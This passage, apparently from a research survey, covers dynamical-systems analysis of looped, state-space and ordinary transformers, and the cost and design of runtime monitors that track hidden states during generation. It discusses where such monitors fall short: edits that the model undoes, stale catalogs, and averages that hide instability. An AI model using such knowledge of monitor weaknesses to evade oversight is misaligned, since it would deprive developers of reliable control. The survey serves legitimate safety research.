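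Farid also used the analysis to build three controllers meant to improve the text, for example by raising the temperature when a loop began. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. His explanation is that the repeated text stays in the context, and changing the sampling cannot remove it.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the problems of a growing context and discrete tokens by changing how the model runs. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Instead of picking one token, Jones averaged the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and used the result as the next input. Each new average replaced the previous one after a fixed prompt, so the context did not grow. The rule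 is

F(x) = Σ p_i(x) e_i

where e_i is the embedding of token i and p_i(x) is its probability when the input is x.

This is an autonomous system with a continuous state, so the standard theorems apply. For ordinary dense transformers, F is smooth and its values stay within a bounded region, which guarantees at least one fixed point and well-defined Lyapunov exponents. At a high enough temperature, F has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every state.

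The Jacobian explains when small differences grow. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it is

(1/T) Σ_p J

where J is the Jacobian of the transformer up to its last layer and Σ_p is the covariance of the embeddings under the next-token probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings of −1 and 1. If both have a probability of 0.5, the variance is 1. If one has a probability of 0.99, the variance is about 0.04, so the loop is 25 times less sensitive. Small differences therefore tend to grow when tokens compete closely.

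Jones scanned fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and studied Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in detail. The loop either settled into repeating text or appeared chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the residual stream. In one region, 30% of the settings met the test for chaos. In a random sample of these, 74% remained chaotic for 100,000 steps, and nearly all the others eventually began to repeat.

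To find out where the growth came from, Jones combined Jacobian factors from the model with the added vector and the model without it, along the same recorded states. The vector's effect on the competition between tokens increased the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while its effect on the rest of the transformer reduced it by 0.49. This causal comparison is limited because Jones did not run the combined models.

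The best evidence comes from predictions that Jones fixed before running each test. When a repeating orbit disappears, the state still lingers near where the orbit was, as it does near the ghost of a fixed point. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long the state would linger. Of 48 forecasts, 42 were correct to within one trip around the orbit. The other six, all at the same transition, were 3% to 5% too short.

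In practice, the chaos also made the text sensitive to rounding. Changing only how requests were grouped for processing, which alters the rounding, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

However, Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system. Some recent methods feed averaged embeddings back into a model, but they let the context grow, so the theorems do not apply directly to them either.

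### Do these results explain how a model works?

Three results support treating dynamical systems analysis of transformers as more than an analogy. Jones made testable quantitative forecasts, and most were correct. Jaca and colleagues changed the attention window and learned what carries a disturbance forward. Farid's formula gives the temperature at which a model is likely to escape a loop of a given strength.

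None of these studies explains how a transformer performs a task. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo disabled negation in a recurrent network by removing three directions from its state, and no transformer study here has a comparable result. Jones's results also depend partly on mathematics that many unrelated systems share. The Qwen loop's transitions to chaos follow the same pattern as a simple equation for insect populations, so the pattern reveals little about how the model handles language.

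The evidence is also limited. Most of these studies are preprints, and their detailed experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Only Jones's broader scans included the 72-billion-parameter model.

On balance, the second position is stronger for ordinary transformers. The measurements are real, but many of them fit simpler explanations that the researchers often did not test. A monitor could still use such a measurement as an alarm without explaining the model, but the measurement would first have to outperform simpler signals, such as the average internal state or the repetitiveness of the text.

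The roadmap's objection also seems largely right about fixed-point analysis. The most successful predictions came after Jones turned the model into a loop that applies one unchanging rule to a fixed-size state. Some newer language models already reuse the same layers or carry a state from token to token, so researchers may not need to alter them this way.

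## Language models with a recurrent state

Two families of language model have a recurrent state by design. Looped models apply the same block of layers several times before they produce a token. Models with state-space or linear-attention layers carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next.

### How a looped model works

A typical looped model has three parts. A few ordinary layers, called the prelude, turn the text into vectors, e. A block of layers then runs several times, and a few more ordinary layers, called the coda, prepare the result for predicting the next token. The block follows the rule

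h(r+1) = F(h(r), e)

where h(r) is the state after r loops. Passing e into the block at every loop, and not just at the start, is input injection. Because e stays constant while the loops run, the system is autonomous and fixed-point analysis applies directly.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four such models:

| Model | Layers in prelude, block and coda | Loops in training | Input injection | Reaches a fixed point |
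|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | no |

The number of loops varied during training for every model except Ouro, and the table gives the typical value. The retrofitted model began as an ordinary Llama model with about a billion parameters.

All four are small, partly because looping takes a lot of computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that training a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro with four loops takes about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters. Their Loopie has 20 billion parameters but only two loops, and it repeats each layer in place before moving to the next. Two loops give a very short trajectory to analyze. GPT-6 Astra reportedly also reuses layers, but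 OpenAI has not released the weights, so outsiders cannot analyze it this way.

### Where the loops lead

Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. They let each model loop 128 times and measured how far the state after each earlier loop was from the state after the last one. In Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, this distance fell quickly and stayed low. In Ouro the state kept drifting. (The distance has to reach zero at loop 128 in any model, so the evidence for convergence is how early it falls.)

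*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical test of convergence. In each loop, attention normally reads the vectors stored for earlier tokens in that same loop. The test replaces these with the vectors from the final loop, which should make little difference if the states have converged. The substitution barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's collapses.

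Even in a converged model, the state keeps changing within each loop. Suppose a block has two layers, the first of which halves the state and the second of which adds 1. Starting from 0, the state after the first layer is 0, 0.5, 0.75, approaching 1 over successive loops, and the state after the second is 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. In the limit, the state alternates between 1 and 2, so each layer has its own fixed point and the block as a whole traces a cycle. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever a block outputs the same state it received, the output of every layer inside it also repeats from loop to loop. A monitor therefore has to compare the same layer across loops, since comparing neighbouring layers would suggest that the model never settles.

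The attention patterns settle along with the state. In every model except Huginn, each loop went through much the same stages as a comparable ordinary transformer does over its whole depth. Some of what interpretability researchers know about ordinary transformers may therefore apply to these models.

The states of a few tokens never reached a fixed point, but cycled from loop to loop or drifted slowly. In Huginn this happened to 0.02% of tokens, and to 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's persona preceded the problem. With that description, about 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them.

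### Why some loops are stable

To explain the effect of input injection, Blayney and colleagues split the rule into a linear part and the rest:

h(r+1) = A h(r) + B e + N(h(r), e)

Here A and B are matrices, and N is everything nonlinear that the block adds. Without N, the state converges if the spectral radius of A, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In a model without input injection, the residual stream carries the old state over unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1, on the border of instability.

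With input injection, A is a matrix the model learns. Its spectral radius was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama. In retrofitted versions of two other small models, it was 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2). A radius of 0.48 means that the linear part eventually cuts any difference between two states roughly in half at each loop. Huginn's value was 0.24, but the formula does not strictly apply to Huginn because it rescales its state after every layer.

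These numbers offer only a limited explanation. In a wide model, the usual random starting weights already put the radius below 1, so training only had to avoid raising it too far. Stability also depends on the nonlinear part, N. With a single variable, if A is 0.48 and N has a slope of 0.6 at the fixed point, the total slope is 1.08 and the fixed point is unstable. If A is 1 and N has a slope of −0.5, the total slope is 0.5 and the fixed point is stable.

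Blayney and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced A. They used at most 16 loops in training, then ran the models for up to 128. The state and the quality of the predictions stayed steady when ρ was 0.25, but with ρ at 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the training range. The released models fit this pattern, since extra loops maintain or improve Huginn's performance but harm Ouro's.

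Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight models and found that two sizes of Ouro behaved differently. They counted a token as settled if the last changes in its state were less than a quarter as large as the first. Over six loops, only 10–19% of tokens settled in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, but 93–96% did in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. This standard is looser than staying close to a fixed point for 128 loops, so the larger model may still drift. The larger model also predicted the text of prompts best at loop 4, the number of loops used in its training, even though most of its states counted as settled.

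A loop can fail without a large increase in the size of its state. In *Agreement Rather than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed the step that rescales Ouro's state between loops and tested the larger model on true-or-false logic problems. Its accuracy after four loops fell from 64% to zero. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had stopped producing valid answers. Yet the length of the state never grew to more than about twice its value after the first loop.

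Small models the team trained without the rescaling did at least as well as those trained with it, so the failure probably happened because the loop no longer matched the one Ouro was trained with.

### What a settled state tells an overseer

If a looped model's state converges, an overseer can infer that further loops would change little, but not what the model has computed. In the network that stores three bits, an analyst could label all eight attractors and then read the memory from the state's location. A looped model with input injection can have a different fixed point for every context, so there may be too many to label.

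The mathematics of convergence has nothing to do with whether an answer is right. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives the standard bound

‖h(r) − h*‖ ≤ L^r ‖h(0) − h*‖

where h* is the fixed point and L, which must be below 1, limits how much of any difference survives one loop. If L is 0.5, at most 0.1% of the initial distance remains after ten loops, whether h* encodes a correct answer or a false one.

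A looped model can converge quickly to a wrong answer. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) varied the strength of input injection in a looped model that solves Sudoku puzzles. At the trained strength of 0.47, the plain loop reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. At 0.1 it did not converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few steps to a unique fixed point that did not solve the puzzle. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) found that the best-performing looped attention networks had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero, which puts them near the border between convergence and instability. So a monitor should not treat fast convergence as a sign of good reasoning.

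Tokens also settle after different numbers of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per loop and stayed below that threshold. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and the number of loops a token needed correlated only weakly with its position (0.14). A monitor that always read the state after, say, ten loops would therefore read some tokens that had converged and some that had not.

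The model's choice of token doesn't settle at the same time as its state. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in the Ouro models, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo, the top choice after the first loop was already the final one for 76–89% of answer tokens. Later loops mostly made the model more confident in that choice. In Huginn, the top choice was final after one loop for only 33% of tokens, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops to reach 90%. Huginn's top choice changed about one and a half times per token on average, even though nearly all its states settled.

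*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains how an answer can stay the same while its score keeps changing. For example, if the scores of two candidates change from 5 and 3 to 8 and 4, the first candidate still wins. Luo and Yu measured how often such harmless changes occur in Huginn and Ouro, and counted agreement with the final answer separately from correctness. Their calculation needs the final scores, so a monitor could not use it while the loops are still running.

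Some looped models have a learned rule for stopping, which could in principle indicate difficulty. In the version *LT2* (2026) describes, a small classifier converts the state after each loop into a number between 0 and 1, and the token stops looping once the sum of these numbers reaches 0.99. If the numbers were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.25, the token would stop after the third loop.

In practice, these rules tend to stop the loops late. Olszowiec and colleagues report that Ouro's rule fired three to four loops after the model's top choice had become final, and that the rule in LoopUS, a looped conversion of a Qwen model, fired almost 17 loops after. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, 2026) reports that simple measures of confidence often do as well as learned rules or better. The loops also don't seem to do more work on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest levels of a maths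 benchmark, the share of tokens that settled changed by less than three percentage points in all eight models.

Developers also have a financial reason to skip the trajectory altogether. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the endpoint of the loops directly while the model processes a prompt. On prompts of about 8,000 tokens, this was up to 1.79 times faster, but it lowered average benchmark scores by 1.0 to 4.5 points. A monitor that relied on the path to the fixed point would have no path to analyze for those tokens.

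### What researchers have decoded from the loops

Looped models can do some reasoning that never appears as text, but small ones still do most of their reasoning on grade-school math problems in text. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Ouro on 200 GSM8K problems without letting it write intermediate steps. Ouro got 6.5% right after one loop, 20.0% after two and 23.0% after four. With written reasoning, it gets 75–77% right after two to four loops. Huginn got only 5.5% right without written steps, even with 32 loops. A larger looped model might do more of this reasoning internally, but nobody has published a comparable test of one.

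*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to read the loops. Its tool averages the Jacobian between an early state and a later one over 1,000 passages of text, then uses the average to estimate which words the early state is pushing the model toward. For example, when Ouro was given the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...", the tool could find the word "Italy", which does not occur in the prompt, in Ouro's internal states from the second loop onward.

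The tool works only over short distances. In Ouro, it could follow "Italy" to the end of a loop but not into the next one. According to Wang and Reid, this is because training makes the state at the end of each loop directly convertible into words, and the next loop then re-encodes it nonlinearly. In Huginn, the tool's range was about two loops, but the same reading works at every loop because independently fitted versions were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.9991).

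In an earlier study of Huginn, Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) decoded the model's states in two ways, which disagreed systematically, and found little evidence of a readable chain of thought. This is compatible with the later result, because finding a concept such as "Italy" in a state is much easier than reconstructing a sequence of steps.

Wang and Reid also tried editing what the models were computing. In Ouro, an edit had to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, edits worked only within about two loops of the point they were meant to affect, and editing only the last stretch of loops was as effective as editing every loop. Huginn recomputes its content from the injected input at every loop, so if an overseer deleted a dangerous concept early on, it would probably return a few loops later.

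Olszowiec and colleagues got results consistent with this when they added random noise to the state at the start of the loops. In models with input injection, noise fifty times as large as the state barely changed the rates of refusals and broken answers. Noise four times as large as the state made models without input injection produce broken or unrelated text, because only the state held the prompt.

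At twice the size of the state, the smaller Ouro still wrote fluently but refused 25% of safety-related requests instead of 73%. However, only 12 of the 73 responses that changed from a refusal followed the harmful request, and many of the others misread it.

Hidden states may also contain information about whether an answer will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Ouro that predicted correctness before the model stated its answer. Most of this information became readable with the second loop. But when comparing different questions, a baseline that used only features of the question predicted correctness about as well, so the probes may have detected hard questions rather than bad reasoning.

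### State-space and linear-attention layers

Looped models are recurrent over loops. State-space layers are recurrent over the tokens of the text, like the networks that classified restaurant reviews. Each layer follows a rule of the form

h(t) = A(x)h(t−1) + B(x)x

where x is the layer's input at token t. In Mamba, the best-known design, A and B depend on that input, so the layer can keep some tokens and let others fade. Linear-attention layers store a matrix instead of a vector but update it in much the same way. In both, the state has a fixed size however long the text becomes.

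If we hold the input constant, A and B are constant too and the rule is linear. With a decay of 0.9 and an input of 1, the rule becomes h(t) = 0.9h(t−1) + 1, whose only fixed point is 10. A state that starts at 0 goes through 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and one that starts at 20 goes through 19, 18.1 and 17.29. The gap between them shrinks by 10% at every step, and both approach 10. Unlike the one-unit tanh network, a single layer that decays this way cannot have two attractors.

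The layer can still store information, but by a different mechanism. When a token doesn't matter, the layer can set A close to 1 and B close to 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged, whatever its value. This mechanism doesn't correct errors in the stored state, whereas the tanh unit would pull the state back to its attractor.

Stacking layers makes the whole model nonlinear, because the state of one layer can determine how fast the state of the next one decays. Stacking does not create several attractors by itself. If the state of every layer decays and the input to the stack stays constant, the first layer settles. The second layer then receives a constant input and settles too, and so on to the top.

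Feeding the model's output back as its next input does change this. Suppose the layer above outputs +1 when its state is positive and −1 when it is negative, and receives that output as its next input:

h(t) = 0.9h(t−1) + sign(h(t−1))

The system now settles at 10 if it starts at 0.1 and at −10 if it starts at −0.1, so it has two attractors and can store a bit. In a language model, the feedback that maintains such an attractor passes through the generated tokens, which a monitor can read.

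Several widely used open-weight families contain recurrent layers of this sort, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and most of IBM's Granite 4.0. These hybrids also keep some ordinary attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens directly, so the recurrent state holds only part of the model's memory. An analysis of that state alone would miss the rest. The developers of the leading closed models mostly do not disclose such details.

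Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, applied a tool from control theory to three Mamba models without attention layers, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. Their Influence Score estimates how strongly a token affects all later states and outputs of a layer. In an example with a decay of 0.9, a token's effects on its own output and the next two are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, totaling 2.71. The calculation works backward from the end of the text and takes the matrices A and B directly from the model.

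Recent tokens had the most influence, and influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers. Only one of the two larger models, which had different training data, gave content words more influence than words like "the". Only that model's scores fell when the input was noisy. Mabrok and Zafari call the score a robust proxy for a model's capacity, but three models are limited evidence for that claim. Their derivation also measures a token's effect on the average of all outputs. This suits an image classifier, but a language model uses each output separately to predict the next token.

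The score could help an investigator find out afterwards which part of a prompt shaped the model's state. It would be less useful while the model is running, because a token's influence depends on tokens that have not arrived yet.

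## What the analysis costs and what could run during generation

Sussillo and Barak could let their search run as long as it needed, because nobody was waiting for the network's output. A runtime monitor must finish within a few milliseconds per token to keep up with a language model. But a developer can do the slow part of the analysis once, before anyone uses the model, and leave only a small calculation for each token.

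### An estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters

The figures below are an estimate, not measurements. They rest on four assumptions:

- The model has 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so its weights take up 16 gigabytes.
- The state is a single vector of 4,096 numbers. The context is frozen, meaning that the stored vectors for earlier tokens stay the same, so one unchanging rule maps each state to the next. (A looped model has such a rule, while an ordinary transformer needs an added feedback loop like the one Jones built.)
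- Running the model once on one state, or one pass, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter.
- The processor sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and reads 3.35 terabytes of memory a second.

The arithmetic for one pass then takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds. A model that serves one user therefore generates about 200 tokens a second, and the processor spends most of that time waiting for memory. The processor could apply the same weights to about 90 states at once with little extra delay, so calculations that handle many states together are much faster than those that must go one step at a time.

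If the analyst searches for fixed points from 600 starting states, as Sussillo and Barak did for their three-bit network, and takes 1,000 steps from each, the searches require about 1.8 million passes. Each step takes about three passes, one to run the model and up to two more to compute the gradient. The processor can run the 600 searches together, so they take about 1.6 minutes.

The full Jacobian has 4,096 columns, one for each number in the state. Computing it takes 0.4 seconds and roughly 8,000 passes, about two per column.

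A monitor might need only the leading modes, those with the largest eigenvalues. We can find the first by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Jacobian until the part along that mode dominates. Software can compute each product without computing the full Jacobian. Fifty products take only about as much arithmetic as 100 passes through the network, but each product depends on the previous one, so the processor has to read the weights 50 times. This takes about a quarter of a second, more than half as long as computing the full Jacobian.

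Fifty products may also be too few to separate modes with similar eigenvalues. If the two largest eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.98, 50 products reduce the second mode's size relative to the first to only 60% of its starting value. Methods that combine all 50 vectors separate such modes better. Finding the selection vector, which determines what inputs the network keeps, would take a second series of products with the Jacobian's transpose and another quarter of a second.

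Projecting the state onto ten stored directions takes about 82,000 operations, or five millionths of the operations in a forward pass. Moving the numbers and starting the calculation would probably take longer than the arithmetic.

| Operation | Arithmetic, in passes | Time | Tokens the model could write in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point search | 1,800,000 | 1.6 minutes | 20,000 |
| Full Jacobian | 8,000 | 0.4 seconds | 90 |
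| Leading modes | 100 | 0.25 seconds | 50 |
| Projection onto ten directions | 0.000005 | negligible | none |

On a server handling many users at once, the amount of arithmetic matters more than the delay. One search would take up computation that could have generated about 1.8 million tokens for other users.

The analysis takes longer for larger models. Under the same assumptions, a model with 70 billion parameters and a state of 8,192 numbers would take 14 minutes for the search and nearly 8 seconds for the Jacobian, even ignoring that it needs several processors. These estimates also leave out the time spent on attention over a long context and on searches that fail to converge.

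The search can be run before generation, but it is too slow to run at every token. For the smaller model, searching 100 contexts would take under three hours. A monitor could compute the Jacobian and the leading modes occasionally during generation, for example after a faster check had flagged a possible problem.

### Every new context changes the rule

The main difficulty is that the context changes during generation, which a faster processor would not fix. Each time an ordinary transformer writes a token, its next pass attends to one more vector, so the rule changes. Even if a search took only a millisecond, its results would describe a rule that the model uses for only one token.

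In the one-unit network, for example, a constant input of 1 removes the attractor at −0.957, so a monitor that still listed that attractor would soon be wrong.

We could treat the whole context as the state, but for 1,000 tokens that state would have about 4 million numbers. Its Jacobian would have 17 trillion entries, about half of them zero because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Both would grow with every token.

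Another option is to average over contexts, as the Jacobian lens does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens, and Wang and Reid used it to find words in the states of looped models. The lens stores one averaged matrix for each layer, so reading a state takes only a multiplication and a conversion into word scores.

Besides saving time, averaging the Jacobian over prompts isolates the model's general tendency to express a concept. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with the model's particular use of the concept in that context. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead uses a Jacobian for one input to break down how Llama 3.2 3B computes its prediction.

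Under the assumptions above, building the lens from 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would take about six hours. Multiplying a state by one stored matrix takes 0.2% of the compute of a pass, and scoring a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens adds about 7%. Watching for ten particular words takes less compute than scoring the whole vocabulary, because the lens assigns each token a fixed direction and the monitor can project the state onto just ten directions, apart from a rescaling step.

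An average can hide instability. If a disturbance is multiplied by 0.5 in one context and by 1.4 in another, the average is 0.95, which looks like slow decay in both. The lens may help a monitor detect which concepts are present, but not whether the model is close to a tipping point in the current conversation.

### A catalog built beforehand

These costs suggest dividing the work in two. Before deployment, the developer would build a catalog:

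1. Run the model on many kinds of text and record its states.
2. Search for slow points in a sample of frozen contexts, and group the ones that recur into regions.
3. Push the state into and out of each region to find out how it affects the output.
4. Choose about ten directions that separate the regions, and fit a surrogate model to the motion along them.
5. Set the alarm thresholds from the surrogate's errors on harmless text.

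At each token, the monitor would project the state onto the ten directions, compare the result with the catalog and the surrogate's prediction, and decide whether to raise an alarm.

For example, a surrogate with two directions might multiply the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.5 at each step. From (2, 1) it predicts (1.8, 0.5). If the state moves to (1.7, 0.6), the error is 0.14. From there it predicts (1.53, 0.3), and if the state jumps to (0.4, 2.1), the error is 2.1. With a threshold of 0.5, only the jump raises an alarm.

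A usable surrogate would also need a term for the input, or every informative word would look like an anomaly. Even then, the alarm would show only that the jump was unusual. To tell whether it was dangerous, the developer would need to know from step 3 what the region does.

The monitor tracks the state along only ten directions, but it can also measure how much of the state lies outside them. If the directions are at right angles to each other and have unit length, it does this by subtracting the sum of the squared coordinates from the squared length of the state. This takes about 8,000 more operations. An unusually large remainder would suggest that the catalog doesn't cover the current state.

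Choosing the right entry is harder because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a conventional search returns a list of fixed points without a rule for which one applies to a given state. Comparing ten coordinates with 10,000 stored points takes about 300,000 operations, but the nearest point may not be the right one. Their expansion network has two layers as wide as the state. For a state of 4,096 numbers, it would take about 0.4% of the computation in a pass, but the developer of a finished model would have to train it on the catalog.

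The design depends on the same regions recurring across contexts, which may not happen, since a looped model can have a different fixed point for every context. In that case, a developer could search thousands of contexts and still have no entry for the next conversation.

### Real-time models of neural activity

Neuroscientists already fit models of neural dynamics before an experiment and run them during it, so only inference has to be fast. One widely used model, *LFADS* (Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues, 2016), is a recurrent network trained to reduce noisy recordings of neural spikes to a few smooth factors. It also estimates the starting state of each trial and any inputs from outside the recorded area.

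*BRAND* (Ali, Bodkin and colleagues, 2024) presents a software platform for closed-loop experiments, in which a computer responds to neural activity as it happens. The platform groups the activity into 10-millisecond bins, so each component has 10 milliseconds before the next bin arrives. With simulated signals from 256 channels, LFADS took less than 6 milliseconds and a transformer built for the same purpose took less than 2.

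In another test, a man with a spinal cord injury used the platform to move a cursor through electrodes in his motor cortex. Decoding took less than 8 milliseconds from end to end without LFADS, and up to 16 with it. The system can keep up despite this delay because its components run in parallel, so one can start on a new bin while another finishes the previous one. A monitor for a language model could likewise lag a few tokens behind, provided that any irreversible action waited until the check had finished.

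More complicated models don't always do better. In another session, the man took a median of 1.76 seconds to reach a target with a linear decoder and 1.79 seconds with a recurrent network.

Erturk and Shanechi (2025), in *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity*, use nonlinear networks to translate recordings of neural activity into a state that follows a linear rule. A Kalman filter, a standard method for correcting a prediction with each new measurement, updates the state. The filter needs only past and present measurements, so the model can run in real time. Several earlier nonlinear models that combine different kinds of recording can't run in real time, because they also use later measurements to estimate the current state. Erturk and Shanechi's model decoded monkeys' arm movements better than the linear and nonlinear alternatives they tested, so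 the extra complexity was worthwhile in this case.

Special hardware can be much faster. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FPGA Deployment of LFADS for Real-time Neuroscience Experiments*, removed the part of LFADS that infers outside inputs and ran the simplified model on a chip with configurable circuits. They reported that it processed a whole trial of 73 time steps, recorded in an earlier monkey experiment, in about 42 microseconds. The network reads each trial forward and backward, so it can't start until the trial is over. A monitor with that design would need to work on short windows of recent tokens to catch a problem before the output was complete.

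A deadline of 10 milliseconds is close to the estimated 5 milliseconds per token, so a fitted surrogate may be fast enough. But the state is easier to interpret in these experiments, because the researchers tell the participant which target to aim for and train the decoder on that information. The developer of a language model usually has no record of what the model is planning.

### Bounds for neural controllers

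Engineers face similar deadlines when a neural network controls a vehicle. Ideally they would prove that the network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given range, but *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) argues that this process, called verification, is too slow to run during operation. Verifying some properties of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, took more than 100 hours.

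That figure comes from the solver in *Reluplex* (2017), and verification has become much faster since. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished, but the competition gave each tool only 116 seconds per property. Speed still depends heavily on the tool, and run times on the same property differed by more than a factor of ten in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The ACAS Xu networks are also small, with 300 neurons and five inputs each.

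Xiang's alternative is an interval observer, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the system's state while it runs. Apart from one further nonlinear term, the lower bound l follows the rule

dl/dt = Al + Φ_low + L(y − Cl)

where A is the linear part of the system and Φ_low is a lower bound on the neural network's output. The last term corrects the bound by comparing the actual measurement y with Cl, the measurement that a state of l would produce. The gain L sets the strength of the correction. The upper bound follows a matching rule.

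An auxiliary network calculates Φ_low by applying positive weights to the lower bounds of its inputs and negative weights to the upper bounds. For example, a unit might have one input between 1 and 2 with weight 2, and another between 0 and 1 with weight −3. The lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. An increasing function such as tanh keeps the two bounds in order, so the calculation can continue layer by layer.

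Before operation, the engineer uses linear programming, a fast method for problems with linear constraints, to find gains that guarantee that the true state stays between the bounds and that the gap between them doesn't grow without limit. During operation, the observer only runs two auxiliary networks, each about the size of the original, and updates the bounds. Xiang tested this on an adaptive cruise control system. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that describes the activation functions differently and tests it on the sideways motion of a simulated vehicle.

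The guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models because it requires activation functions that never decrease, and SiLU, which Llama models use, decreases before it rises. The bounds can also become very loose, because treating related quantities as independent introduces errors that accumulate in a deep network. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x as independent gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

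An interval observer estimates quantities that the sensors don't measure, while a developer can read a model's whole hidden state but must determine which states are unsafe. For cruise control, the distance to the car ahead provides an obvious limit, but no single number in a hidden state has such a clear meaning. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, also consider it difficult to apply control methods directly to AI, because these methods rely on explicit mathematical descriptions of the system.

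### What would make the catalog stale

Wang and colleagues warn that a system's state and parameters during use may differ from those assumed offline. A catalog for a language model would have the same weakness. Any further training changes the weights, so the developer would have to repeat at least part of the search and test the regions again. Lower numerical precision, a different number of loops, longer contexts or new tools could also alter the dynamics. If users make new kinds of requests, the state may enter regions that the catalog doesn't include.

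This problem is more severe in brain-computer interfaces. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* reports that neurons' baseline firing rates can change within minutes and their responses within days, so many decoders need daily recalibration. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* adds that recalibration interrupts normal use. A language model's weights don't drift on their own, so its catalog could last longer if the developer kept the model and its setup unchanged.

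The developer would still need to notice when the catalog no longer fit. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a way to detect this from neural activity alone, without knowing what the user intends. In two participants who used fixed decoders over 142 and 28 days, its instability measure had correlations of 0.93 and 0.72, respectively, with changes in cursor performance.

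A similar check on a language model would compare each day's projected states with those in the catalog, which would take very little compute. It could detect a broad change in how people use the model. But one dangerous conversation among millions would barely affect the comparison, so the monitor would still have to evaluate each conversation separately.

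## Monitors that follow hidden states as a model generates

Several monitors now track either a model's hidden states or vectors computed from its text, from one token to the next. Those described here use relatively simple measurements, such as how close the state is to a region associated with harmful requests, or how well a fitted matrix predicts the next vector. None of them searches for fixed points or explains a mechanism inside the model.

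A monitor can read many states without using dynamics. Suppose a probe scores four successive tokens in one reply 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and those in another reply 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both replies average 0.5, although the risk is rising in the first and falling in the second. Only a monitor that uses the order of the scores can distinguish them. The most informative test of such a monitor therefore compares it with a static probe, which reads a single state, or with a plain average. Few studies have made this comparison.

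### Transition maps for small recurrent networks

In 2019, Xiaoning Du and colleagues published DeepStellar, an early monitor of this kind for recurrent networks. They recorded a network's hidden states on its training data, reduced them to a few principal components and divided the reduced space into a grid. Then they counted how often the state moved from each cell to each other cell. These counts give a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next cell given the current one.

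Du and colleagues compared two inputs by the share of cells that both visited, or by the share of moves between cells that both made. Only the second measure depends on the order of the cells. If one input takes the state through cells A, B, C and D and another takes it through A, C, B and D, they visit the same cells but share no moves.

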